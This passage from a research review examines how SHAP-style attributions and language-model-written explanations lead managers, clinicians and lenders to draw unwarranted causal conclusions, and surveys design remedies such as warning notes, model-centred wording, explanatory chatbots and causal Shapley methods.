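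The Portuguese trial therefore gives moderate evidence that showing caseworkers a list of factors can change, and sometimes worsen, their judgements, but only weak evidence that false causal beliefs are the reason.

### Recruiters and personnel managers

There is much less evidence from management than from medicine and credit. No published study appears to have shown managers a list of "attrition drivers" and recorded what they then did to keep staff. The closest recent studies are about recruitment.

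In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) showed 410 personnel managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants. Each manager first saw a version without an explanation, modelled on a real product, and then a version with one of three explanations: the important features, a "what if?" counterfactual, or the model's general ranking criteria. Whichever explanation they saw, managers' average ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale covering trust, usefulness and similar qualities.

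Participants also answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five statements about each dashboard, such as "the person in second place has more suitable skills". The table shows the average number of correct answers without and with the explanation, grouped by how well participants said they understood AI. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium | High |
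|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactual | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Understanding clearly improved in only one of the nine groups. That group began with the lowest score in the table, so much of the gain, which Kalff and Simbeck call "astonishing", may be a return to a normal score. Understanding fell significantly in four of the other eight groups, and tiredness may have contributed because the plain dashboard always came first. The study shows that managers can like an explanation and still misread it. It does not show that they misread it as a causal claim, because the statements concerned what the dashboard displayed.

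Recruiters may also pay little attention to explanations. Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2024), in *Creating Healthy Friction*, asked ten recruiters, ten company representatives and ten job seekers to choose the best match from five recommendations. Each person did this once with real explanations and once with random ones. The real ones didn't significantly improve speed, accuracy, trust or perceived usefulness. Thirty people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The participants were also judging on behalf of an imaginary candidate or company.

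Schellingerhout (2024) reports in a later summary, *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems*, that participants often gave quite different reasons from the system's, even when they agreed with its choice. A recruiter who ignores an explanation is unlikely to learn a false cause from it. But she may choose the system's top candidate for her own reasons and assume that the system's ranking was based on the same ones.

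### Spending money on a "top driver"

Companies often use these models to predict customer loss, where misreading an explanation as causal can waste money. A manager who sees advertising listed as a top driver of renewals may increase the advertising budget, even if advertising has little effect on them. With real customers, it is hard to know what would have happened without the increase. Dillon and colleagues set every effect in the simulated subscription business, so they could compare the SHAP results with the true effects.

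They simulated 10,000 customers and fitted a model to eight features. The three most important were the discount offered, the advertising money spent on each customer and the number of bugs reported.

| Feature | What the SHAP charts suggest | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Larger discounts reduce renewals | Small increase |
| Advertising | More advertising increases renewals | None |
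| Bugs reported | More reports increase renewals | None |
| Regional economy | A stronger economy increases renewals | Increase, estimated well |
| Sales calls | More calls increase renewals | Increase, underestimated |

The charts are therefore misleading about all three top factors, but accurate about the economy, which is unrelated to the other features. Discounts look harmful because sales staff give the largest ones to customers who seem least interested. The charts understate the effect of sales calls because calls lead to other interactions with the customer, and the model attributes part of the calls' effect to those interactions.

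Advertising is probably the most dangerous of the three, because many managers already believe that it increases renewals. In the simulation, the company spends more on advertising to heavy users and recent upgraders, who renew more often anyway. The fitting procedure favors simple models, so it uses advertising as a proxy for these two real causes. A manager who checked the list against experience would reject the claim that bugs increase renewals but accept the same claim about advertising, although neither has any effect.

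Dillon and colleagues show that the company's existing data are enough to correct the mistake about advertising. Their method predicts each customer's advertising and chance of renewal from the other features, then compares those predictions with what happened. Customers who got more advertising than predicted did not renew more often than predicted. The method fails for discounts because the company has no record of how much each customer needs the product, so discounts still appear to drive customers away. To learn the effect of discounts, the company would have to vary them at random.

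Discounts cause renewals in the simulation, but the effect may be too small to justify the spending. In the simulation's formula, raising a discount from nothing to 50% increases a customer's chance of renewing by at most about four percentage points. Suppose a subscription costs $100 and 50 out of 100 customers would renew at full price, bringing in $5,000. If all 100 were offered half price, at most about 54 would renew, bringing in $2,700.

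Nobody knows how often real managers make such mistakes, but there is some evidence about researchers, who should know better. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from explanations of the model. One example is a paper that claimed to show what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and advised hotel managers to plan their services accordingly.

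Ragodos and colleagues also ran simulations with straight-line relationships and found that the attributions often got even the direction of a relationship wrong. One reason is that SHAP compares each person with the average. If sales calls help and a customer has had fewer than average, SHAP gives calls a negative attribution, and a manager who reads the minus sign as "calls put this customer off" will stop phoning.

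## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

A manager can misread a SHAP chart. If a language model, a program that generates text, first turns the SHAP values into a paragraph, the paragraph may already contain the same mistake, and she may have no chart to check it against.

Companies can have a separate model make the prediction, use a method such as SHAP to calculate each input's share of the prediction, and use a language model only to put those shares into prose. Or the language model can give the answer itself, such as a diagnosis or a lending decision, and then explain it. Unsupported causes can get into the text either way, but from different sources.

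### Turning attributions into prose

*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) includes several texts that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote from the same five SHAP values. The prediction being explained came from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, fitted to German credit records. The random forest classed the applicant, a 22-year-old woman who rented her home and wanted to borrow €3,632, as a good credit risk. Cedro and Martens gave GPT-4.1 her details, the prediction and the SHAP values. They used prompts from Explingo and XAIstories, two research systems that turn SHAP values into prose, and some variations on those prompts.

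The loan amount had a share of +0.13, and all the other shares were negative. Cedro and Martens give a sample narrative about an applicant with the same loan, age, housing and sex, in which a positive share counts towards bad credit risk. Reading the signs this way fits the prediction, since the five shares add up to −0.09. The table compares the sample narrative with three of the generated texts.

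| Text | Loan amount (+0.13) | Age 22 (−0.12) | Renting (−0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample narrative | Counts against her | Counts for her | Counts for her |
| Explingo, no examples in the prompt | Against | Against | Against |
| Explingo with rules for writing a narrative | Against | For | Against |
| XAIstories | For | Against, but outweighed | Against, but minor |

If the sample has the signs right, the first Explingo text is wrong about all four negative factors, including age and renting. The XAIstories text reverses the effects of the two largest factors. GPT-4.1 may have lacked information about which outcome a plus sign favoured. These are false claims about the model being explained, and anyone who has the SHAP values and knows what the signs mean can catch them.

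The XAIstories text also gives reasons that SHAP values cannot supply. It suggests that a large loan "may signal confidence in repayment ability", and that a 22-year-old might raise concerns because of a limited credit history. Another version ends by saying that "responsible young renters can still be reliable borrowers". GPT-4.1 was given shares of a score and wrote claims about how borrowers behave. Some of these claims are plausible, and young people do tend to have short credit histories. But if the sample is right, being 22 improved this applicant's score, so the text gives a sensible reason for the opposite effect.

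Even the sample narrative adds an order that isn't in the numbers, because a story needs one. In it, the model "starts by looking at" the loan amount, and her age then pulls the assessment back. A random forest has no such sequence, because its trees check features in different orders and the software combines their results. SHAP also averages over every order in which the features could be added.

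### Explaining its own answer

When a language model gives the answer itself, there may be no attribution to compare its explanation with. Suppose a lender asks a language model to assess a loan application, and it recommends refusal "because her late payments show that she is under financial strain". This sentence makes one claim about the model, that the late payments led to the recommendation, and another about the applicant, that she is under financial strain. The lender could test the first claim by deleting the late payments from the file and asking again. The model could have written the same sentence even if both claims were false, because it has learned from text what reasons people usually give for refusing a loan.

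Many recent language models generate a long "reasoning trace" before they answer, which looks like a record of how they reached the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) warns against reading it that way. The paper cites research in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. It also notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary instead of the trace itself.

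A language model can also write an explanation for an existing answer, including one produced by another model. In the dermatology study, GPT-4V gave a medically plausible reason for another model's wrong diagnosis. A text written to justify an answer will usually contain reasons for it, whether or not the answer is right.

### An audit of 14,922 explanations

The largest test of how often language models add unsupported causes used data from phones and wearable devices. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took records of American college students' activity, sleep and mood from three earlier studies. They picked out 829 days on which one of these measures was unusually low for that student, and asked language models what might have contributed. The study doesn't match either arrangement exactly, because a simple formula flagged the days and the language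 models then explained them from the raw records. It is closer to the second because there were no attributions.

The three models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, all small by the standards of 2026. Each model explained every day six times, once for each combination of three amounts of data and two prompts. The smallest amount covered activity, sleep and mood over three days. The second added records such as phone use and conversations, and the third also added context such as deadlines, location or the academic calendar. The open prompt asked for an explanation with few restrictions. The bounded prompt told the model to use only the evidence listed, to propose no cause it could not trace to the data, to treat missing values as missing and to express uncertainty.

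A larger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked each explanation for 16 faults in five groups:

- unsupported causes (three items), such as treating two things that occurred together as cause and effect
- missing context (three items), such as ignoring gaps in the data
- too much confidence (three items)
- errors of timing (four items)
- unsupported diagnoses (three items), such as inferring that a student was anxious or burnt out.

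Under the open prompt, explanations averaged between two and three faults, about one of which concerned causes. The models committed 39% of the possible causal faults in one set of records, 33% in another and 30% in the third, a higher rate than for any other type of fault. Overconfidence came next, at 23% to 26%, and timing errors hardly ever occurred. The typical explanation described the unusual day correctly but then added a cause, such as stress or a disrupted routine, that the records did not establish.

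In one case, a student's mood score fell from 3 to 2 to 1 over three days. GPT-5-nano reported the fall accurately and then suggested possible causes, and the judge marked seven faults. Another record listed 25.67 hours of sleep on a day flagged for poor sleep, presumably a data error. GPT-5-nano noted that the value was unusual for that student and offered possible explanations.

### How much did the instructions help?

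The bounded prompt reduced faults by 37% to 42%, depending on the set of records, but the reduction varied much more between models. The table gives the average number of faults out of 16 under the open prompt and then the bounded prompt, converted from Zhu and colleagues' scores.

| Model | StudentLife records | GLOBEM records | CollegeExperience records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 3.4 → 1.3 | 3.3 → 1.3 | 3.2 → 1.3 |
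| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.7 → 2.4 | 2.5 → 2.0 | 2.2 → 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.9 → 1.1 | 0.9 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 1.0 |

GPT-5-nano had the most faults under the open prompt and improved the most, while Qwen barely changed. An instruction that works well with one language model may therefore do little with another, so a company that changes its supplier would need to test the instruction again.

The bounded prompt and the list of faults largely overlap, so part of the improvement shows only that the models followed instructions, not that the explanations became more useful. An explanation can avoid every fault by describing the data without suggesting anything, as a few of the published examples do.

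More data didn't reliably reduce faults. In the StudentLife records, the number of faults under the open prompt stayed the same however much data the models were given. The number fell in the other two sets, but mainly because Llama had almost no faults when given the most data. GPT-5-nano had slightly more faults with the most data than with the least in all three sets. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra context can replace guesswork with facts but can also give a model more material for a story. A deadline in the calendar makes stress an easy explanation for a bad night, but it doesn't show that the student was worried about the deadline.

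The exact figures depend on a strict standard. Zhu and colleagues told the judge not to use common sense to justify an explanation, and they count a cautious phrase such as "may suggest stress" as a fault if the records contain no evidence of stress. But the open prompt asked what *may* have contributed, so a guess labelled as a guess was a reasonable reply, and many readers would not be misled by it. However, the open prompt contained mild reminders to separate observation from interpretation and to avoid unwarranted certainty, so a prompt without them might produce worse explanations.

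The human check on the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also limited because it compared two of the researchers with each other and not with the judge. They separately assessed 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation had any fault. They agreed 86% of the time on individual faults, but most faults are absent from most explanations, so two people who nearly always answered "no" would also agree often. The check shows that people can apply the list of faults fairly consistently, but not that the judge applied it as they would.

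Even so, the main result is probably sound, because unsupported causes were the most common fault in all three sets of records and a stricter or looser judge would be unlikely to change that. The rates for larger models could be quite different. No students or other readers saw the explanations, so the audit can't show whether anyone would have believed them.

### How readers judge the explanations

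Palod and colleagues did test readers, though using answers to exam questions. They gave 125 people who had finished high school eight difficult problems each in mathematics, physics or chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow a discussion of the problems but not solve them. DeepSeek R1, a language model that generates a reasoning trace, had answered half the problems correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

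There were five groups of 25. One saw only R1's answers, and the other four also saw an explanation, which was either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a separate argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the last two kinds after R1 had answered.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
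|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72% |

The last column records whether people felt the explanation helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to the arguments for the answer, which were written by DeepSeek V3, a model that played no part in producing the answer. These arguments might happen to match what R1 did, but they are not a record of it. A high helpfulness rating is therefore poor evidence that an explanation describes how a system works. The traces may have scored lowest because they are long and hard to follow, regardless of how they relate to the answer.

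In Palod and colleagues' data, people told right answers from wrong ones better when they saw an explanation, although the researchers conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. People who saw only the answers accepted right ones six percentage points more often than wrong ones, so they were close to guessing. The gap was 15 or 16 points with a summary or a one-sided argument, and 21 with a trace or with arguments for and against. "False trust", which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest without explanations, at 47%. It was 44% with a one-sided argument and 41% with arguments for and against.

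People who saw the one-sided argument accepted slightly more wrong answers, but the difference of four percentage points could easily be due to chance. Arguments on both sides gave the most encouraging result, because people who saw them accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones than the group without explanations. Each group had only 25 people, so this result also needs repeating.

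When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. Perhaps a clear trace made them less critical, or perhaps R1's traces were more muddled when its answers were wrong, which would make confusion a useful warning. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't control which traces people found helpful.

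The finding on how people understand explanations is more relevant to causal beliefs than the wrong answers to physics problems, which are not false beliefs about causes. If people read a text written after the answer as an account of how the system reached it, they will probably read a paragraph about a patient or an employee the same way. They would then have to notice separately that the paragraph also contains claims about the world.

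### Understanding that nobody checked

Adding prose to a chart makes people feel they understand it better. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 128 people saw seven charts, including a SHAP chart of a patient's risk of death and a chart of the factors in a credit risk model. They saw each chart once alone and once beside a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. With the text, they rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale and their trust in the prediction 0.26 points higher. An earlier run with 63 other people and an older language model produced similar gains.

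The study didn't measure accuracy or test whether participants had understood a chart, could spot an error or would follow a wrong prediction. Trust rose mostly among people who also felt that they understood more. The researchers accept that the text may have taught people something, or may have sounded logical enough to create an illusion of understanding. Such an illusion is a serious possibility, since Chromik and colleagues found signs of one among people who read SHAP explanations.

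The prompt may also have raised trust, because it required GPT-5.6 Sol to end with how the chart helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. Participants read, next to a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't help them understand the chart. A company that used a similar prompt could raise customers' trust without explaining anything more clearly.

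The circuit board text also included a caveat that the heatmap showed where the model had detected an anomaly, not why the anomaly had occurred. A language model can therefore write explanations that separate claims about the detection model from claims about the world. It is unclear how many participants noticed the caveat, because no question depended on it.

The gains were largest among people who seldom used explanation tools. They may have had the most to learn, but they are probably also the least able to tell when a text includes claims that its chart doesn't support.

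### The case for telling a story

Cedro and Martens think explanations should contain more causal language. They argue that most software produces descriptions, which list features and their shares, and leaves readers to work out how the items fit together. They cite linguistics and psychology research in which connecting words helped people read faster, remember more and understand better. They also cite the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who held that a story explains an event only if it includes things causally relevant to that event. One of their four rules is that a narrative should "explicitly identify the underlying cause-effect mechanisms" behind a prediction.

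There are good reasons for this. The rule calls for an explanation of why the *system* made a prediction, which is a causal claim about the model, and such claims can be true. Readers also tend to infer causes from a bare list, or even from "associated with", so stating the correct explanation might keep them from inventing a wrong one.

SHAP gives each feature's share of a prediction but does not supply a mechanism. A language model told to identify one has to get it from elsewhere, most easily from what it has learned about borrowers or patients in general. This can lead to speculation, as in the texts about the 22-year-old applicant. Adding the four rules to XAIstories' usual prompt, which already asks for a narrative, did not remove the speculation. The line about responsible young renters comes from the version with the rules.

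Cedro and Martens also propose a score for how causal an explanation is. It combines the frequency of 19 phrases, such as "due to" and "therefore", with a measure of how quickly the text becomes predictable. A higher share of these phrases improves the score, whether or not the causes are real. The researchers treat faithfulness to the SHAP values as a separate question, which other tests address. But a developer who used this score alone would reward the wording most likely to mislead.

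They know that counting words can go wrong, and they wrote a meaningless paragraph to show the weakness of the standard measures. It includes the claim that the outcome "is what it is, because the model made a prediction". The paragraph contains "therefore" and "as a result" within 64 words. Their sample narrative contains the same two phrases but is almost twice as long. The predictability measure may separate the two texts, but it would do so by how they flow, not by whether one thing in them caused another. They also scored texts without asking any readers what they understood.

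Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked readers questions about causes. They used two causal diagrams, one showing how private tutoring affects test scores and the other how interest rates affect inflation and unemployment. After the researchers had reviewed each diagram, their software turned it into two texts with the same facts. One text stated directly which variables affected which, and the other presented the same relationships through a story about a fictional character with a goal.

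In an online experiment, 240 people in China each read one kind of text, alongside the diagrams, and answered six questions. Those who read stories got 91.5% of the answers right, and those who read the direct text got 87.9%. The main analysis found no reliable difference, while a secondary analysis slightly favoured stories. Three-quarters of participants got all six questions right, so the test was too easy to show much difference between the texts.

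Stories helped most, by about nine percentage points, on two questions about how an effect changes when an analyst holds something else fixed. In the tutoring diagram, for example, tutoring changes how much students study on their own, which changes their scores. An analyst who compares only students who study equally on their own will miss that part of tutoring's effect. A sequence of events may make the middle step easier to remember, but two questions are too few to be confident.

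Stories also made people feel more present in the situation, but did not make them trust the model more. The average trust rating was slightly lower with stories, though the difference could be due to chance. In a separate study, 24 people could switch between the diagram, the direct text and the story. Twenty used the direct text to check details, such as whether an effect was positive or negative, and seven complained that the characters and plot were distracting.

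These results suggest that a story can communicate causes at least as well as a plain statement when someone has already worked out the causes. The researchers supplied the diagram, and the software checked every text for causal claims that the diagram didn't support. A lender or employer with only a predictive model and its SHAP values has no diagram to check a story against.

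## Which design choices reduce unwarranted causal conclusions?

A lender with only a predictive model and its SHAP values can't tell an applicant what causes people to default. But it can choose how to word the explanation, what to print beside it and whether to test it on readers first. Most of these choices are supported by sensible reasoning but little direct evidence. The exception is the warning note, because one experiment measured how a note changed what people would recommend.

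### A note about correlation

Tešić and Hahn wrote the note for their second salary experiment, borrowing the idea from health warnings on tobacco and from research on correcting misinformation. They divided 271 people into six groups. Two groups read nothing about AI, two saw the system's prediction about Tom, and two saw the prediction with counterfactual explanations. In each pair, one group also read a note.

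Participants read a note on its own page, headed "Important note", and saw a reminder before they answered the questions. For people who saw explanations, the note began "AI systems learn correlations in data". It then warned that a factor correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause it, and that the explanations were also about correlations. The prediction group's note left out the part about explanations, and the control group's note gave only the general rule that correlation does not imply causation.

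Among people who saw explanations, those who also read the note recommended the features significantly less strongly. Their recommendations were no longer clearly different from those of people who had seen only a prediction, so the note cancelled the extra effect of the explanations. But they still recommended the features more strongly than people who had never heard of the AI system, so the note did not cancel the effect of the prediction.

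The note had no significant effect on how well people thought the features predicted salary. This suggests that it did not simply make them distrust the system, which would probably have lowered those ratings too. However, the note lowered recommendations for almost all nine features, so it may have made people more cautious in general without helping them distinguish plausible causes of a higher salary, such as a master's degree, from implausible ones, such as an office plant. A doctor who took such a warning too far might dismiss a real cause, such as smoking. Some participants may also have guessed from the warning which answer the researchers wanted.

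The salary experiment took less than nine minutes on average, so it can't show whether the effect would last. A nurse may see the same alert many times in a shift, and people tend to stop reading a message that never changes, which is why hospitals already have trouble with staff ignoring alerts. Experienced staff may need the note less than the participants did because they know more about the factors, but they also have less time to read it. A hospital or employer could show the note only when someone is about to act on a factor. That might keep people reading it for longer, though the experiment didn't test this either.

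### A warning that answers the reader's question

A general note leaves readers to work out which of their conclusions it rules out. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tested a chatbot that does this for them by telling them when the explanation on the screen can't answer their question, and why.

The 316 participants saw a model's scores for applicants for a higher credit card limit. About half got SHAP bars as the explanation, and the others got curves showing how one applicant's score would change as a single feature varied. Some participants had only a short note on what the explanation communicates. Others asked a chatbot at least five questions about each of two applicants. One version of the chatbot only pointed out the explanation's limits, while the full version also gave a different explanation that did answer the question.

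Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanation contained enough information to answer only four of them, and the right answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| | Short note only | Chatbot states limits | Chatbot also gives a fitting explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP bars: recognized a question they can't settle | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
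| Curves: recognized a question they can't settle | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SHAP bars: correct on questions they can settle | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

The last row shows that people hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. Some of the improvement over the short note may come from practice, since people spent six or seven minutes talking to the chatbot. Xuan and colleagues also based the chatbot's list of limits partly on mistakes people made in the team's earlier interviews, and the test covered the same kinds of mistake. The difference between the two versions of the chatbot is more convincing, because people spent about as long with each.

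The extra time is a burden for a busy clinician. Telling people only about the limits also made them rate the SHAP bars as less detailed, and adding the second explanation reversed this. Every question was about the model, so someone could answer them all correctly and still believe that a listed feature causes people to default.

### Making the model the subject of the sentence

The explanation "Late payments: high risk" could be a claim about the model, the world or what to do. Naming the model makes clear which claim the company can support. The table shows a credit notice and a sepsis alert reworded for each claim, from weakest to strongest.

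| Claim | Credit notice | Clinical alert | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the model | Our model gave you a lower credit score because your file shows late utility payments. | The model gave this patient a higher sepsis score because of a low blood pressure reading. | Not these sentences; the salary experiment used a similar form |
| About the world | Paying utility bills late makes people default. | Low blood pressure is bringing on this patient's sepsis. | Not these sentences; people rated "makes" as strongly causal in headlines |
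| About action | Paying your utility bills on time will make you likelier to repay. | Raising this patient's blood pressure will prevent the sepsis. | Not these sentences |

Only the first row is true in both examples, but naming the model is not enough to prevent a causal reading. Each explanation in the salary experiment described what "the AI system would have predicted" if Tom had been different, and people who read these explanations still recommended the features more strongly. The experiment didn't test explanations that left the system out, so naming it may still help a little.

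Wording that refers explicitly to the model's prediction may help writers more than readers. Ragodos and colleagues found that three-quarters of the business papers they sampled used attributions to decide whether a feature had a positive or negative influence. In one typical sentence, the writers interpret a positive SHAP value as a "facilitative effect" on the outcome. A researcher who had to begin with "The model's prediction was higher because" would be more likely to notice that the SHAP value was not evidence about the outcome.

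The sentence should also give the comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists "Compared to what?" among the choices hidden in an attribution, and proposes a ten-item checklist for researchers to report such choices. A late payer's 17.2 points, for example, are measured against the average borrower, not someone who pays on time. If a notice leaves this out, the applicant may misjudge how much paying on time would help, but each added detail makes the notice longer and less likely to be read.

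### Explaining why an odd feature predicts the outcome

Readers who can't see why a feature matters may make up a reason. *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) describes an experiment in which Schuff and colleagues highlighted random words in reviews as signs of a good or bad opinion. Participants invented reasons why those words were predictive.

Qu, Arguello and Wang tried to prevent unwarranted causal conclusions by showing readers where a pattern comes from. They trained models to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones and picked out words whose link to the rating seemed counterintuitive. "Problems" predicts a good review because people write "without any problems". "Fit" predicts a bad one because buyers seldom mention the fit unless it is wrong.

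In one study, 300 people judged whether individual words predicted good or bad reviews and whether an AI system should treat each word as strong evidence. They also listed situations in which a reviewer might use the word that way. Participants were split into six groups, one of which had no help. The others saw example reviews, common phrases containing the word, a pie chart of how many good and bad reviews contained it, or the pie chart with either the examples or the phrases.

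People without help did no better than guessing. People who saw only the pie chart made more accurate judgements, but the situations they listed weren't significantly better, so they seem to have accepted the pattern without learning the reason for it. The pie chart with phrases improved both. The question about strong evidence is a weak measure of understanding, because the right answer was always "yes" and anyone who became more willing to trust the model would have scored better.

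The approach Qu and colleagues used could plausibly prevent some false causal conclusions, though they didn't ask about causes. If a doctor learns that asthma lowers a pneumonia risk score because asthmatics used to go straight to intensive care, the doctor doesn't need to assume that asthma protects the lungs. But someone has to know the reason. A phrase from a review often makes it obvious, whereas a personnel file that records six absences doesn't show whether the employee was ill or avoiding a manager. A language model could guess the reason, although instructions to keep to the evidence reduce guessing in some models.

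The approach also depends on noticing which features need explaining. Qu and colleagues used a language model to find words that people would consider odd, and its judgements correlated strongly with people's (0.91). But a feature can be misleading without seeming odd, as advertising was in the simulated subscription business.

### Keeping advice separate from the prediction

Readers who want to know what to do will look for an answer in whatever is on the screen. Before building their chatbot, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people about the SHAP bars for a fictional applicant called Alex. One noticed that three features had counted against Alex and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". The bars did not show that the values were low or that raising them would help.

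A designer could put advice in a separate panel from the prediction and require separate evidence for it. For the employee with a 34% risk of leaving, the prediction panel would list time in grade, the small pay rise and the sickness absences. The advice panel would include promotion only if the company had evidence, ideally from a trial, that promotions keep people like this employee. Absences would stay in the prediction panel. Software that selects factors only because a manager can change them would put absences in the advice panel, since a manager can restrict sick leave.

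The evidence for separate panels is indirect. The full chatbot worked better than the version that only stated limits, which suggests that people are less likely to misuse an explanation if they can get their answer elsewhere. But showing more explanations isn't enough. In the interviews, people who saw three explanations side by side often settled on one and used the others to confirm their misreading of it, so each panel would need a sentence on what it can't show.

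The main difficulty is finding something to put in the advice panel. A company that has never tested its retention measures would have to run a trial or leave the panel empty. A lender that wanted to offer recourse aimed at improvement would need causal knowledge that it may not have.

Factors that don't belong in the advice panel should stay visible elsewhere. In the UK credit study, people judged decisions better with a description of all the data than with a list of only the features the algorithm used.

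### Methods that need a causal diagram

The choices so far change only how the numbers are presented. Another approach is to calculate different numbers, using a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects.

Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values in 2020. These use the ordinary Shapley formula but change how the software fills in unknown features. If $S$ is the set of known features, its value is

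$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $do$ means that someone sets the known features to this person's values from outside. The unknown features then change only if they are effects of the known ones in the diagram. In a model of bicycle rentals, setting the season to winter lowers the temperature, but setting the temperature does not change the season.

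Heskes and colleagues compared two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, when the temperature in Washington was about 13°C and the model predicted about 6,200 rentals. Interventional SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to the temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, because 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. To calculate them, the user only has to put groups of features in causal order (here the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather) and specify whether the features within a group influence one another or share a hidden cause, rather than draw a complete causal diagram.

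*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) addresses the false associations that colliders create. In its example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Glucose is a collider because both diabetes and carbohydrates raise it. For a reading of 130 on the paper's scale, the formula gives a chance of diabetes of about 57% for someone who ate 50 grams of carbohydrate and 5% for someone who ate 70 grams, because the larger breakfast explains more of the glucose. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a big breakfast seem to protect against diabetes.

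Their method, causal context Shapley, measures what a feature $X_j$ adds to a set $S$ of other features as

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

and then averages over all such sets with the usual Shapley weights. $Y$ is the real outcome, not the model's score. The formula only observes the feature in question but sets the others from outside. If someone could set a patient's glucose to 130, the reading would no longer be a sign of diabetes, and there would be nothing for breakfast to explain. Breakfast therefore gets zero, while glucose keeps its importance. By the same reasoning, muscle mass would get zero in the kidney example.

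Causal Shapley values still make breakfast look protective, which Martin and Haufe count as an error. As a claim about the model it is correct, since a good model does lower the score of someone who ate more. The two methods answer different questions, and neither produces a list of things to change. The lender's example shows why. Late payment has no effect on default there, but a distressed borrower who pays late would see these shares for it:

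| Late payment's share | Distress not recorded | Distress recorded, correct diagram | Distress recorded, arrow reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley | 17.2 points | 0 | 8.6 points |
| cc-Shapley | 17.2 points | 8.6 points | 8.6 points |

In the last column, the diagram wrongly shows late payment causing distress. Causal Shapley values then wrongly attribute harm to late payment. The lender couldn't detect the mistake from its two columns of data, because either causal direction fits them equally well.

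cc-Shapley gives late payment 8.6 points even with the correct diagram, because it removes the associations that colliders create but keeps those that come from a common cause. Martin and Haufe accept ordinary associations deliberately. Glucose is an effect of diabetes, so a method that counted only causes would give the most useful feature in their example nothing. A wrong diagram can also defeat the method's main purpose. If an analyst drew arrows from breakfast and glucose to diabetes, cc-Shapley would return the ordinary Shapley values, and breakfast would look protective again.

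cc-Shapley also takes a lot of computation. It requires two fitted models for each combination of a feature and a set of other features, and 20 features have more than 10 million such combinations. Martin and Haufe also assume that the diagram is correct and that no hidden factor affects two of its variables. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the diagram from the data with a standard method, the PC algorithm. In its basic form, that algorithm also assumes no such hidden factors, so it would not solve the lender's problem.

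Heskes and colleagues acknowledge that user studies are still needed to show whether causal Shapley values meet practitioners' needs. Calling a number "causal" might even increase over-trust, since few readers would know that it depends on an assumed causal diagram. These methods could prevent some serious misreadings where specialists agree on the diagram, as they may for a well-studied disease, but lenders and employers rarely have a diagram that good.

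### Testing readers before release

A company can find out whether people misread its screen by asking them a question about it. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked such a question in two experiments with 546 people, reported in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*. Participants saw SHAP charts for a predicted house price and said what would happen to the prediction if a feature increased. The right answer was "You cannot tell", but 91% expected the price to rise or fall.

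Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, for example that more crime must mean cheaper houses. Using a different chart didn't solve the problem. On the test as a whole, people did about equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, which stack the shares one after another, but worse with force plots, which push the positive and negative shares against each other. Redesigning the charts made little difference, and people who knew more about AI did slightly worse overall.

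That question was about the model's prediction. To detect a false causal belief, a company would have to ask about the world and about action too. An employer testing the resignation panel could ask:

| Question | Answer the panel supports |
|---|---|
| Did the absences raise this employee's risk score? | Yes |
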